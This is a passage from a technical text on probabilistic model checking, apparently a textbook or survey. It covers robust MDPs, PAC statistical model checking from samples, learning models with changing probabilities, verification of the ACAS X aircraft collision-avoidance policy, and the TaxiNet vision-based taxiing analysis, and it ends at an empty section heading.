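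In an s-rectangular set, nature's choices for different actions in the same state can be linked, but different states remain independent. Suppose action a normally succeeds with probability 0.8 and action b with 0.6, and nature can lower these probabilities by at most 0.4 in total. Nature knows the policy but must divide the 0.4 between the actions before the policy picks one. If the policy always takes a, nature lowers a's probability by the full 0.4, leaving a success probability of 0.4. Always taking b gives only 0.2. A policy that tosses a fair coin between them succeeds with probability 0.7 − ½ · 0.4 = 0.5, however nature divides the 0.4. The best policy may therefore have to randomise.

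The value 0.5 can also be found by calculating how much of its budget of 0.4 nature needs to hold the policy to a given value v. To do this, nature must lower every action to v or below. For v = 0.6, it needs only 0.2, so it can force a lower value. For v = 0.4, it needs 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which exceeds the budget. For v = 0.5, it needs 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which uses the whole budget. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses this kind of search, halving the range of possible values at each step.

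If choices in different states are linked, as when two successive steps have probabilities p and 1 − p or one die is used throughout a game, the set is not rectangular. Treating the states as independent still gives a safe bound, since it only adds possibilities for nature, but the bound can be as loose as 0.81 when the true maximum is 0.25.

### How fast robust MDPs can be solved

Policy iteration also works for rectangular robust MDPs, but it has to evaluate each policy against the worst choices of nature. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, points out that this means solving an entire MDP in every round, in which nature picks the actions. A round of value iteration takes much less computation.

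Most of the recent theory concerns discounted rewards and whether an algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) bounds the number of rounds of robust policy iteration for a broad class of (s, a)-rectangular sets. For 100 states with two actions each and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is on the order of a million rounds, compared with about 10³⁰ deterministic memoryless policies. The algorithm as a whole is not known to be strongly polynomial, because each round requires solving a linear program.

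The rounds are also easier for simpler sets. An L∞ set allows each probability to differ from a given value by at most a fixed amount, as with the Orchard die. An L₁ set limits the sum of the differences. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves the result in its title for a fixed discount factor, and *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives strongly polynomial bounds for both L₁ and L∞ sets. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, improve these bounds and extend them to general intervals, whose widths can differ. They also write the whole problem as a single linear program by encoding a sequence of policy-iteration rounds.

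These results are worst-case bounds, not measured running times. They also do not carry over directly to reachability probabilities, which are not discounted. The bound on the number of rounds contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and this factor grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

The work on L∞ sets gives a reason to want exact values that also applies to Zeroconf. With discounting, value iteration easily guarantees a small absolute error, but a small relative error is harder to guarantee. Zeroconf needs a small relative error because the probability of a duplicate address is 1.6 · 10⁻¹⁰.

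## Checking a system known only from samples

An interval model needs bounds on its transition probabilities, and one way to get them is to watch the system run. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) tests how well this works for MDPs with hidden probabilities. The program had to bound the maximum probability of reaching a goal, but could only choose actions and observe the next state.

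The result of such an analysis depends partly on which samples were drawn, so the program returns a lower and an upper bound with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. At 95 percent confidence, the bounds enclose the true value in at least 95 percent of repetitions of the whole procedure.

### Simulating whole runs

The simplest form of statistical model checking simulates complete runs and counts the successes. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed. If n independent runs each succeed with the same unknown probability, the observed fraction is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to have

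n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, the formula gives ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. This number doesn't depend on how many states the model has, so the method avoids state-space explosion. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that work on biological models spurred the method's development, and that it works particularly well when a model has no choices and the question covers a limited period.

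Without a time limit, it is unclear when to stop a simulated run. Suppose a state leads to the goal with probability τ, to failure with probability τ, and otherwise back to itself. The probability of reaching the goal is ½, however small τ is. But if τ is one in a billion, a run will probably still be in the same state after a million steps and look just like a run trapped forever. One proposed method stops runs at random and corrects the result for the missing part. According to Ashok and colleagues, guaranteeing that this method converges requires facts about the chain that are as hard to compute as the answer.

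Simulating an MDP raises a different problem, because every run has to follow some policy. Some tools choose actions at random, but this estimates the probability under that one random policy instead of the maximum or minimum over all policies. There are usually far too many policies to simulate separately. However, an MDP with two actions in each of 1,000 states has only 2,000 state-action pairs, and a program can sample each of them.

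### From counts to intervals

This second approach builds a model from the samples in four steps:

1. Run the system and count how often each action in each state leads to each successor.
2. Divide the total allowed error probability among the transitions.
3. Use the counts and each transition's share to compute a confidence interval for its probability.
4. Solve the resulting interval model for the lowest and highest possible values of the answer.

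If every interval contains the true probability, the interval model includes the real MDP, so the true answer lies between the two computed values. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the error probabilities of all the intervals, even if the errors are dependent.

If the total allowed error probability is 0.05 and there are 1,000 transitions, each transition gets 0.00005. An interval of plus or minus 0.01 then requires ln(40,000)/0.0002, or about 53,000 samples, compared with about 18,400 for a single transition. The number per transition grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the allowed error probability. But if each transition belongs to a different action, the total is about 53 million samples.

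### How small errors grow

We may learn little about the whole system even from 53 million samples. Suppose a task consists of 1,000 steps that each succeed with probability 0.999. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An interval of plus or minus 0.01 around 0.999, capped at 1, runs from 0.989 to 1. The task's probability of success could then be anywhere from 0.989¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00002, to 1.

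Loops can also magnify an error. In the example with τ, suppose the true probabilities of reaching the goal and of failing are each 0.0001 on each pass through the loop. If the estimates are 0.00015 and 0.00005, each is off by only 0.00005, but the computed probability of eventually reaching the goal is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

Since the 1,000-step task involves no choices, simulating whole runs is much more efficient. It takes 18,400 runs to estimate the probability of success to within 0.01. Many runs fail early, so the average length is 632 steps and the total is about 12 million steps.

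### An experiment with hidden probabilities

Ashok and colleagues tested two settings. In the black-box setting, the program had the initial state, the available actions in each state it visited, and a lower bound p_min on the nonzero transition probabilities. In the grey-box setting, it also had the number of successors of each action. Every simulation began in the initial state.

The program needs p_min to recognise end components. Suppose every sample of an action has led back into the same group of states. If the action can leave the group, it does so with probability at least p_min each time, so the probability that n samples all stay inside is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. If p_min is 0.001 and the allowed error is 0.00005, the program needs about 9,900 samples before it can treat the action as staying inside the group.

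For some systems, p_min is easy to find. Chemical reaction rates usually have known bounds, and one can read the probabilities from a PRISM description without building the state space. For a system that nobody has modelled, p_min is an assumption that samples cannot confirm. If any transition has a probability below p_min, the guarantee does not apply.

The program computes a lower limit for each transition probability and considers the best and worst cases for the remaining probability. Suppose five samples of an action reach the goal once and fail four times. With an allowed error of 0.1, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(10)/10), or 0.48. Failure therefore has probability at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and success has probability at most 0.68. If 500 samples are split equally between the two outcomes, the bounds on each probability are about 0.45 and 0.55.

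In the black-box setting, the remaining probability might belong to a successor that the program has not seen, and the program has to allow for that successor having any value from 0 to 1. In the grey-box setting, once every successor has appeared, the remaining probability must belong to successors the program has seen, so the bounds can be much closer together.

The program alternates between 10,000 simulated runs and a calculation based on all the counts so far. It chooses actions at random in the first round and then favors those with high upper bounds, so most samples come from states that a good policy might visit. Because each calculation could be wrong, the program allots half of the total allowed error probability to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on.

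The tests covered 16 problems, 11 on MDPs and five on stochastic games, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The table shows the bounds for six of the MDPs.

| Model | States | True value | Grey-box bounds | Black-box bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 498 | 0.5511 | 0.5508–0.5514 | 0.5477–0.5564 |
| Consensus | 272 | 0.1083 | 0.1039–0.1133 | 0.0694–0.2404 |
| CSMA | 1,038 | 0.5 | 0.4993–0.5005 | 0.3792–0.6643 |
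| FireWire | 83,153 | 0.5 | 0.4968–0.5025 | 0–1 |
| WLAN | 2,954 | 1 | 1–1 | 0.1332–1 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 0.0000 | 0.0000–0.0001 | 0–0.0586 |

In the grey-box setting, the bounds were less than 0.01 apart on 15 of the 16 problems, and on eight they gave the exact answer. The true value was 1 in all eight, so the graph alone determined the answer. In the black-box setting, the bounds were less than 0.1 apart on only six problems, and on five the program learned nothing. On four of those five, it did not finish the first 10,000 runs.

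The Zeroconf result shows how hard it is to bound rare events by sampling. The upper bound of 0.0586 is correct but of little use for the duplicate-address probabilities in the previous section, which were as low as 1.6 · 10⁻¹⁰. A version of the 41-state Haddad–Monmege chain was also difficult. After 30 minutes, the grey-box bounds were 0.1086 and 0.987, and the true value was 0.7. Runs on this chain rarely reach either end, so the program samples the most informative transitions least.

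These results were still a large improvement on an earlier algorithm with a PAC guarantee, which would have needed between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸²⁵¹⁷ steps on the 16 problems before it could update a single estimate.

The guarantee means the bounds are probably correct, but they may still be far apart. Ashok and colleagues prove that a slightly more cautious version eventually reaches any desired precision, but the number of simulations in their proof is far too large for practical use. They leave open whether the version they tested always converges.

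### Getting more from the same samples

The data can often support tighter bounds than Hoeffding's inequality gives. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares the inequality with methods designed for yes-or-no outcomes, including the Clopper–Pearson interval. The interval's upper limit is the success probability at which a result at or below the observed one would occur with probability δ/2, and its lower limit is the success probability at which a result at or above the observed one would occur with probability δ/2.

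Clopper–Pearson intervals improve on Hoeffding's inequality most when a probability is close to 0 or 1. If 18,400 samples all succeed, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit of 0.99 at 95 percent confidence, while Clopper–Pearson gives 0.9998. In the 1,000-step task, suppose each step fails in 53 of its 53,000 samples. With the same error allowance as before, the Clopper–Pearson intervals put the whole task's probability of success between about 0.19 and 0.59, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gave a range from 0.00002 to 1.

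For probabilities near ½, the gain is smaller. In tests on worst-case sample numbers, Meggendorfer and colleagues found that better intervals alone reduced the number of samples by a factor of between 1.20 and 1.44. The larger savings came from the structure of the model, which shows that some probabilities need no estimate:

- If the graph shows that a state reaches the goal with maximum probability 0 or 1, the probabilities of its transitions do not matter.
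- Actions that stay inside an end component need no estimates, because collapsing the component removes them.
- If an action has two successors, an interval for one of them also gives the interval for the other.
- If a run passes through several states where only the final exit matters, the program can sample the whole passage and estimate the exit probabilities directly.

The last of these covers the 1,000-step task, which has one entry and two exits, success and failure, so 18,400 samples of the whole task can replace the estimates for 1,000 separate steps. If the passage contains choices, the program must sample each combination of them separately. Ten states with two actions each can give 1,024 combinations, so the tests applied this idea only to short chains of states.

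To measure the combined effect, Meggendorfer and colleagues collected a fixed set of samples and computed bounds with the older method. They then gave the improved method more and more of the same data until its bounds were at least as tight.

| Model | Distance between bounds | Samples, older method | Samples, improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf with deadline | 0.042 | 61,140 | 455 |
| Zeroconf | 0.066 | 8,880 | 112 |
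| FireWire with deadline | 0.075 | 56,160 | 24,732 |
| Pacman | 0.172 | 1,560 | 99 |
| Consensus | 0.338 | 5,520 | 754 |
| WLAN with deadline | 0.914 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 |

Across nine problems, the improved method needed between 2 and 134 times fewer samples to match the older method's bounds. However, those bounds were sometimes almost useless. For the last model in the table, the bounds were still 0.914 apart after 179,046 samples.

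These experiments also assume that the program may sample any part of the system, including unsafe states. This assumption is reasonable for a simulator but not for a real aircraft or robot, which could be damaged.

### One learned model for many questions

So far, the samples have been used to answer a single question. A Markov chain learned from them could also be used to answer later questions, but the reliability of the answers depends on the type of question.

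Learning a chain from samples works well for some properties, such as the probability that a machine fails before it returns to its starting state. Suppose we observe many runs, each from the start until one of these two events happens, and use the observed transition frequencies as the chain's transition probabilities. The chain's failure probability is then exactly the fraction of observed runs that failed, because the runs enter and leave each intermediate state equally often. Learning the whole chain therefore takes no more samples than estimating this one probability.

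No finite number of samples is enough to guarantee a learned model that is accurate for every LTL formula. Suppose a coin is fair and the learned model gives heads a probability of 0.501. An LTL formula can express that more than half of the first 100 million tosses are heads, by listing all the sequences for which this is true. Its probability is about ½ for the real coin and almost 1 for the learned one. More samples bring the estimate closer to ½, but unless the estimate is exactly right, a formula about a longer series of tosses will again have very different probabilities for the two coins.

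A single guarantee can cover all formulas in computation tree logic (CTL), an older relative of PCTL without probabilities. A nested CTL formula only concerns whether an event is possible or certain. In a finite chain, this depends on the graph, so reachability matters for only finitely many sets of states.

The learner must know which transitions are possible, since a rare transition may not appear in the data. If its estimated probability is then 0, a state that reaches the goal with probability ½ may appear never to reach it. Laplace smoothing prevents this by adding a small number to the count of every possible transition. The number of samples needed still depends on how much the chain magnifies errors, as in the loop with τ.

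### When the probabilities change

The confidence intervals also require the system to stay the same while the samples are collected. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.9 for its first 50,000 samples, and then a part wears out and the probability falls to 0.5. After another 3,000 samples, the overall success rate is about 0.877. With a margin of 0.01, the interval runs from 0.867 to 0.887, which contains neither the old probability nor the new one.

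*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) uses intervals that can move when new data contradicts them. Each interval has a low weight and a high weight, which set how many samples the earlier estimate counts for. The method uses the high weight if the new data agrees with the interval and the low weight if it does not.

For an action that either succeeds or fails, the initial interval for the probability of success is 0.0001 to 0.9999, and the initial weights are 5 and 10. Suppose that eight of the first ten samples succeed. The observed frequency of 0.8 is inside the interval, so the method uses the high weight, and the new limits are (10 · 0.0001 + 8)/20 = 0.40 and (10 · 0.9999 + 8)/20 = 0.90. Both weights then increase by ten, to 15 and 20. If only two of the next ten samples succeed, the observed frequency of 0.2 is outside the new interval,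 so the method uses the low weight of 15, and the interval becomes 0.32 to 0.62.

Users can stop the process at any time and compute the best policy for the worst case within the current intervals. They can cap the weights so that old data never counts for more than a chosen number of samples. With a low cap, the method adapts faster but converges more slowly if nothing changes.

Suilen and colleagues tested this on a chain of 30 states in which one action usually advances and another usually returns to the start. After 100 to 100,000 runs, they swapped the probabilities of the two actions. Of the methods tested, only theirs found the best policy both before and after the change. They left out PAC intervals because the guarantee has no meaning once the probabilities change.

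The method gains this flexibility by giving up the PAC guarantee, even for a system that never changes. In the tests without changes, a policy usually did at least as well in the real MDP as the interval model predicted. Single estimates without intervals were often too optimistic. In a betting game with a 20 percent chance of winning each bet, they led to poor policies until the learner had seen almost 10,000 runs.

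### When the states leave something out

Counting transitions also relies on the Markov property, so the state must include all relevant history. Suilen and colleagues use this property to split each run into separate experiments, one for each action taken.

The bursts of message loss from the previous section violate this assumption. Suppose a link loses 1 percent of messages after a successful delivery, but 50 percent after a loss. In the long run, it loses about 2 percent of messages. A learner with a single state for "ready to send" will estimate this figure accurately and calculate that four messages in a row are lost with probability 0.0196⁴, or about 0.00000015. The true probability is 0.0196 · 0.5³, or about 0.0025, more than 16,000 times as high. More samples make the estimated loss rate more precise, but they do not correct the probability calculated for four losses in a row.

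The remedy here is to include the result of the last message in the state. If nobody knows what the state should include, automata learning can try to infer it from observed behaviour. The learner compares what happens after different histories. Histories that end in a delivery are followed by different behaviour from those that end in a loss, so the learner creates a state for each. Earlier messages make no further difference, so two states are enough.

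One well-known algorithm of this kind is L*, which researchers first developed for automata without probabilities and later adapted to MDPs. Others have adapted the Baum–Welch algorithm, which estimates the probabilities of models with hidden states. When outcomes are random, deciding whether two histories belong to the same state is a statistical problem. Distinguishing a loss rate of 0.50 from one of 0.51 can take tens of thousands of samples of each history, and a difference that appears only after a rare event may never show up in the data.

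According to Suilen and colleagues, the L* methods for MDPs make strong assumptions about the structure of the system and return single estimates for the probabilities instead of intervals. A model checker can compute an answer from such a model, but without a bound on the error caused by limited data.

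## ACAS X: checking an aircraft collision-avoidance policy

ACAS X warns pilots when another aircraft is about to come too close and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers built their model by hand instead of learning it from samples. They modeled an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP, assigned penalties to near collisions and to alerts, and computed the policy with the lowest expected penalty. The result is a large table of numbers that an onboard computer consults once per second.

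ACAS X's predecessor, TCAS, uses rules that engineers wrote and adjusted over many years. By the time Kochenderfer (2010) proposed computing the rules instead, the justification for some of them had disappeared. TCAS also depends on pilots responding as its designers assumed. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb.

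ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft with pilots on board, is now an international standard. RTCA, a US standards body, published *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2018), and a matching standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took effect in February 2020. The FAA says it stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II equipment in March 2022. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted ACAS Xa in November 2022, that European approval followed in March 2025, and that the system is now in use. RTCA (2025) lists ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft, as still awaiting its FAA standard.

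### Two aircraft as a decision process

The first complete account of the method is by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*. Their basic model has two aircraft approaching head-on, and five state variables:

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Height of the intruder relative to one's own aircraft | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, in steps of 100 |
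| Own climb rate | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, in steps of 250 |
| Intruder's climb rate | the same |
| Time until the aircraft meet horizontally | 0 to 40 seconds |
| Current advisory and time until the pilot responds | 23 combinations |

The model has 21 · 21 · 21 · 41 · 23 states, or about 8.7 million. A first advisory tells the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The system can later strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse it or withdraw it. An aircraft that is not following an advisory accelerates up or down at random.

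The model assigns a cost of 1 to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A first alert costs 0.01, a reversal 0.01 and a strengthening 0.009, while each second without an advisory reduces the total cost by 0.0001. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos write that they chose these values "somewhat arbitrarily", with a low cost for an alert compared with a near collision.

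Because the time variable counts down, 40 rounds of value iteration solve the model completely, with no need for a stopping test. The calculation took less than a minute and produced a 263 MB table. In one example encounter, the table gave an expected cost of 0.012 for "descend", 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for "climb", so the system issued a "descend" advisory.

Real aircraft also turn, so nobody knows exactly when they will meet. The designers computed the probability of each possible meeting time separately, and the system uses these probabilities to average the costs for those times. This approximation needs 500 MB, whereas a single table for the three-dimensional problem would need more than a terabyte. Researchers have also tried to replace such tables with neural networks, partly to save memory.

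### Rebuilding the model

von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, rebuilt this MDP from the 2011 report. They did not have access to the current version, so their findings concern an early design and not the certified product.

In the model, a pilot who has not yet responded to an advisory does so in each second with probability 1/6 if it is a first advisory and 1/5 if it is a strengthening or reversal. There are 13 combinations of advisory and pilot response, and each of the three flight variables has 21 grid points, which gives 40 · 21³ · 13 = 4,815,720 states. With 101 grid points per variable, there are 535,756,520 states.

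PRISM could load a simplified version of the model as a decision diagram, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou gave up on the analysis after ten minutes. Because existing tools also could not express the interpolation between grid points or load a finished table, the two researchers wrote their own model checker. It keeps only the values for the previous second in memory, which cuts memory use to 2.5 percent of what it would otherwise be, and it recomputes transition probabilities when it needs them.

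They used the induced chain of the finished table to check three PCTL properties.

The highest probability of a near collision from any starting state, 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, was 6.92 · 10⁻⁴. Given that the pilot always responds immediately, it was 2.30 · 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower. Most near collisions in the model therefore involve a pilot who responds late or not at all.

The model checker also produced likely examples of near collisions in which the pilot responds promptly. In one, the pilot's aircraft starts 1,000 feet below the intruder and climbs fast enough to pass well above it. With 22 seconds left, the intruder's climb rate starts to increase. Seven seconds later, the pilot's aircraft is only 50 feet above the intruder, and the system tells the pilot to descend. At that moment the intruder's climb rate begins to fall, and the aircraft end up 100 feet apart.

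**No advisory although a near collision is likely.** The formula is

P=?[F (P=1[X COC] ∧ P>0.1[F NMAC])]

where COC ("clear of conflict") means that no advisory is active and NMAC is a near mid-air collision. If both aircraft fly level within 100 feet of each other's height and no advisory is active, this probability is 1 from about 12 seconds before they meet. Such situations are rare, however. From the starting states, the highest probability of getting into one was 0.3 percent.

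In a **split advisory**, the system issues an advisory, withdraws it and then issues another. In one example with a pilot who responds promptly, the system advised a climb for two seconds, withdrew the advisory, and a second later advised a descent. A pilot who has just heard that the danger is over may well be slow to react to the next alert.

### Optimal, but not acceptable

Neither the silence nor the split advisory requires an error in the optimisation. The costs can make both of them optimal.

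A late advisory always incurs the penalty for alerting but may do little good. From level flight, the modelled manoeuvre takes about five and a half seconds to move an aircraft 100 feet, even if the pilot responds at once. In the designers' first model, the pilot always took five seconds to respond, so the table never included a first alert in the last five seconds.

Adjusting the penalty for an alert may not solve the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a near collision has a penalty of 1, and the policy must alert whenever the probability of a near collision is above 0.1 and stay silent whenever it is below 0.01.

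| Situation | Risk without alert | Risk with alert | Best choice if an alert costs 0.01 | Best choice if an alert costs 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late and dangerous | 0.300 | 0.295 | silence (0.300 against 0.305) | alert (0.299 against 0.300) |
| Early and mild | 0.006 | 0.001 | silence (0.006 against 0.011) | alert (0.005 against 0.006) |

In both situations the alert lowers the risk by 0.005, so any cost below 0.005 produces an alert in both and any higher cost produces none. No single cost gives the required behaviour. The designers would have to require an alert in the first situation or give alerts different costs in different states.

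The split advisory follows a similar pattern. With the published costs, changing directly from "climb" to "descend" costs 0.01, while withdrawing the first advisory for one second and then issuing the new one costs 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099. If the collision risk is nearly the same either way, the split has the lower total cost. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggest this as a possible cause but did not test it.

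Penalizing split advisories would also require a larger state. After an advisory is withdrawn, the state records only that no advisory is active, so a second alert looks the same as a first. One extra bit could record whether an alert has already occurred, just as the automaton in the service-robot example recorded which rooms the robot had visited.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou propose deriving the costs from the desired results instead of choosing them by intuition. The user sets limits on near collisions, alerts and the other measures, then uses a Pareto-curve search like the one for the service robots to find costs whose optimal policy meets those limits. In their experiments, little more than 100 policies were enough. The method handles trade-offs between quantities that already have a cost, but a split advisory has no cost until somebody thinks of adding one.

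### What the grid does to the answer

Aircraft move continuously, but the MDP has only grid points. If an aircraft is between two points after a one-second step, the model splits the probability between them, giving more to the nearer one. This keeps the average position correct but adds randomness that the real motion lacks.

Suppose the height difference changes steadily by 750 feet per minute, or 12.5 feet per second. On a grid with 100-foot steps, it changes by 100 feet with probability 1/8 each second and otherwise stays the same. After 40 seconds, the average change is 500 feet, which matches the true change, but the standard deviation is √(40 · 100² · 1/8 · 7/8), or about 209 feet. That is about twice the vertical distance that defines a near collision. With 20-foot steps, the standard deviation is about 61 feet.

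The grid distorts the climb rates less because they already vary at random. In von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model, it adds only about 12 percent to the variance of each one-second change in climb rate. This is probably one reason a finer grid for height improved their results much more than a finer grid for climb rates.

They used three methods to evaluate the original table and a new one computed on a grid with 41 points per variable. The encounters had starting heights chosen to make a collision likely, so the results are not probabilities per flight.

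| Evaluation | Near collision, original table | Near collision, new table |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with 41 points per variable | 4.85 · 10⁻⁴ | 4.19 · 10⁻⁴ |
| Grid with 101 points per climb rate and 201 for height | 2.90 · 10⁻⁴ | 2.31 · 10⁻⁴ |
| Simulation without a grid | 2.48–2.58 · 10⁻⁴ | 2.06–2.16 · 10⁻⁴ |

For the original table, the coarser grid gives a probability almost twice the simulated one, and the finer grid, with more than a billion states, still overestimates it by about 15 percent. A numerically exact result for the grid can therefore be inaccurate for the aircraft. The errors here were on the safe side, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou note that this is not guaranteed.

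The grid can also change which policy looks better. On the 41-point grid, the new table was better than the original on every measure, including a slightly lower alert rate. On the finer grid, it alerted more often (0.631 against 0.625).

Refining the grid while keeping the same costs unexpectedly produced policies that issued significantly fewer alerts than the original table but had a significantly higher probability of a near collision. Their total expected cost, the designers' own measure, was still lower because the reduction in alert costs outweighed the increase in collision costs. When the costs were chosen by the search described above, a finer grid reduced the probability of a near collision to about 83 percent of the original table's.

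### Changing the assumptions about pilots and sensors

The simulation without a grid used the same equations for aircraft and pilots as the model, so it could reveal only the error from the grid. If the optimiser and the model checker both assume that pilots respond with probability 1/6 per second, the check cannot show that real pilots are slower. Under this assumption, the probability that a pilot has not responded after 15 seconds is (5/6)¹⁵, or 6.5 percent. If the true response rate were 1/12 per second, it would be 27 percent. Late responses cause most near collisions in the model, so the response rate matters a great deal, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou varied only the grid.

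They compare their example of a prompt pilot with the Überlingen accident. The comparison is doubtful because one Überlingen crew did the opposite of what its system advised. In their model, a pilot either follows an advisory or moves at random, and never deliberately acts against it.

The designers had tested their policies on models other than the one used for optimisation. They optimised one policy for a fixed amount of random vertical movement and tested it with amounts from zero to almost twice as much. It did worse when the movement was stronger than assumed, but still had far fewer near collisions than TCAS. For a harder test, they generated a million encounters from a model based on nine months of radar data:

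| Policy | Probability of a near collision | Probability of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 0.0113 | 0.929 |
| Optimised for one model | 0.000875 | 0.932 |
| Optimised for the worst of three models | 0.000295 | 0.963 |

The last policy comes from a simple robust MDP with three levels of random movement. It is safer than the other two but alerts more often.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also tested policies with different simulated pilots. A policy optimised for a pilot with a fixed delay led to more near collisions when the pilot's delay was random. Policies optimised for random delays were less sensitive to such changes.

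Sensor errors had a larger effect in one set of tests. The simulated sensor's errors had a standard deviation of 10 degrees in the intruder's direction and 50 feet in its distance. The system averaged the costs in the table over the positions consistent with the measurements. In a million mostly head-on encounters, the sensor errors raised the number of near collisions from 1 to 29 under the new system and from 61 to 75 under TCAS, so the tests with perfect sensors had greatly overstated the new system's advantage. In the encounters based on radar data, the same errors made little difference to safety but raised the new system's alert rate from 12 to 20 percent.

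Genin, Schmidt and colleagues later extended the analysis in *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016). They modelled flight and ACAS X as a Markov chain and computed, from every state, the probabilities of chosen events and the most likely paths to them. Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues also extended it, by simulating sensor noise and differences between pilots in detail. They argue that existing validation methods for collision-avoidance systems account for these only to a limited extent.

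Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, used proofs without probabilities to determine the positions and speeds for which the advice of ACAS X is safe under precisely stated assumptions. Such a proof holds however likely each manoeuvre is, as long as the assumptions allow that manoeuvre. According to Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X severely restricted what the intruder could do, which limits how far their guarantees apply to real encounters.

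## A taxiing aircraft steered by a neural network that reads camera images

ACAS X receives heights and distances as numbers, with sensor errors that engineers can describe by a standard deviation. TaxiNet, a neural network from an experimental Boeing system, receives only a photograph of the taxiway, from which it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. A controller uses these estimates to steer towards the centreline, and then the camera takes the next image.

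Modeling this directly would require the probability of every possible image at every position, in all kinds of light and weather. In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoided this by replacing the camera and the network with a table of how often each true position leads to each estimate.

### From images to a Markov chain

The construction has five steps:

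1. Divide the positions, up to 8 metres either side of the centreline, into five zones of 3.2 metres each. Divide the headings, up to 35 degrees either side, into three zones of about 23 degrees each. Anything beyond these limits is an error state.
2. Run the network on test images whose true position and heading are known, and count how often it reads each true zone as each estimated zone. This table of counts is a confusion matrix.
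3. Divide each count by the total of its row to get probabilities.
4. Combine the table with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion. In each step, the table supplies a random estimate for the true state, the controller picks an action for that estimate, and the motion model gives the next state.
5. Ask PRISM for the probability of reaching an error state.

Boeing supplied 11,108 images for the counts. For the heading, they were:

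| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The network recognises a left heading with probability 2,010/2,101, or 0.957, but a right heading with probability only 0.516. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference. They also note that the network never mistook one side of the centreline for the other. However, it misclassified 211 of 1,972 right headings as left.

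The table's size depends on the number of zones, not the size of the network, so the method also works for very large networks. To keep the chain simple, the study uses separate tables for position and heading, which assumes that errors in the two estimates from one image are independent.

### A version with three positions

Suppose an aircraft can be on the left, in the centre or on the right of the taxiway, and tests give these reading probabilities:

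| True position | Read as left | Read as centre | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Centre | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Right | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the network outputs "left", the controller steers one position to the right, and if it outputs "right", one position to the left. If it outputs "centre", the controller makes no correction. Without a correction, an aircraft in the centre stays there, but one at the side is still pointing outwards and leaves the taxiway.

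In the resulting chain, an aircraft in the centre stays there with probability 0.9 and moves to a side with probability 0.1. From a side, it returns to the centre with probability 0.8 and leaves the taxiway with probability 0.2. Let cₙ and sₙ be the probabilities of leaving within n steps from the centre and from a side. Both are 0 for n = 0, and after that

cₙ = 0.9cₙ₋₁ + 0.1sₙ₋₁

sₙ = 0.8cₙ₋₁ + 0.2

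| Steps | From the centre | From a side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.0558 | 0.2304 |

Without a step limit, the probability of leaving the taxiway would be 1, because the aircraft always has some chance of leaving it within the next two steps. The TaxiNet analysis therefore also limits the number of steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a short limit sufficient because the system only steers the aircraft from one waypoint to the next.

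These invented probabilities are more favourable than the measured ones. In a three-position TaxiNet model from *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), the reading is correct with probability 0.962 in one position, presumably the centre, but only 0.602 and 0.319 in the other two.

### Results, and how certain they are

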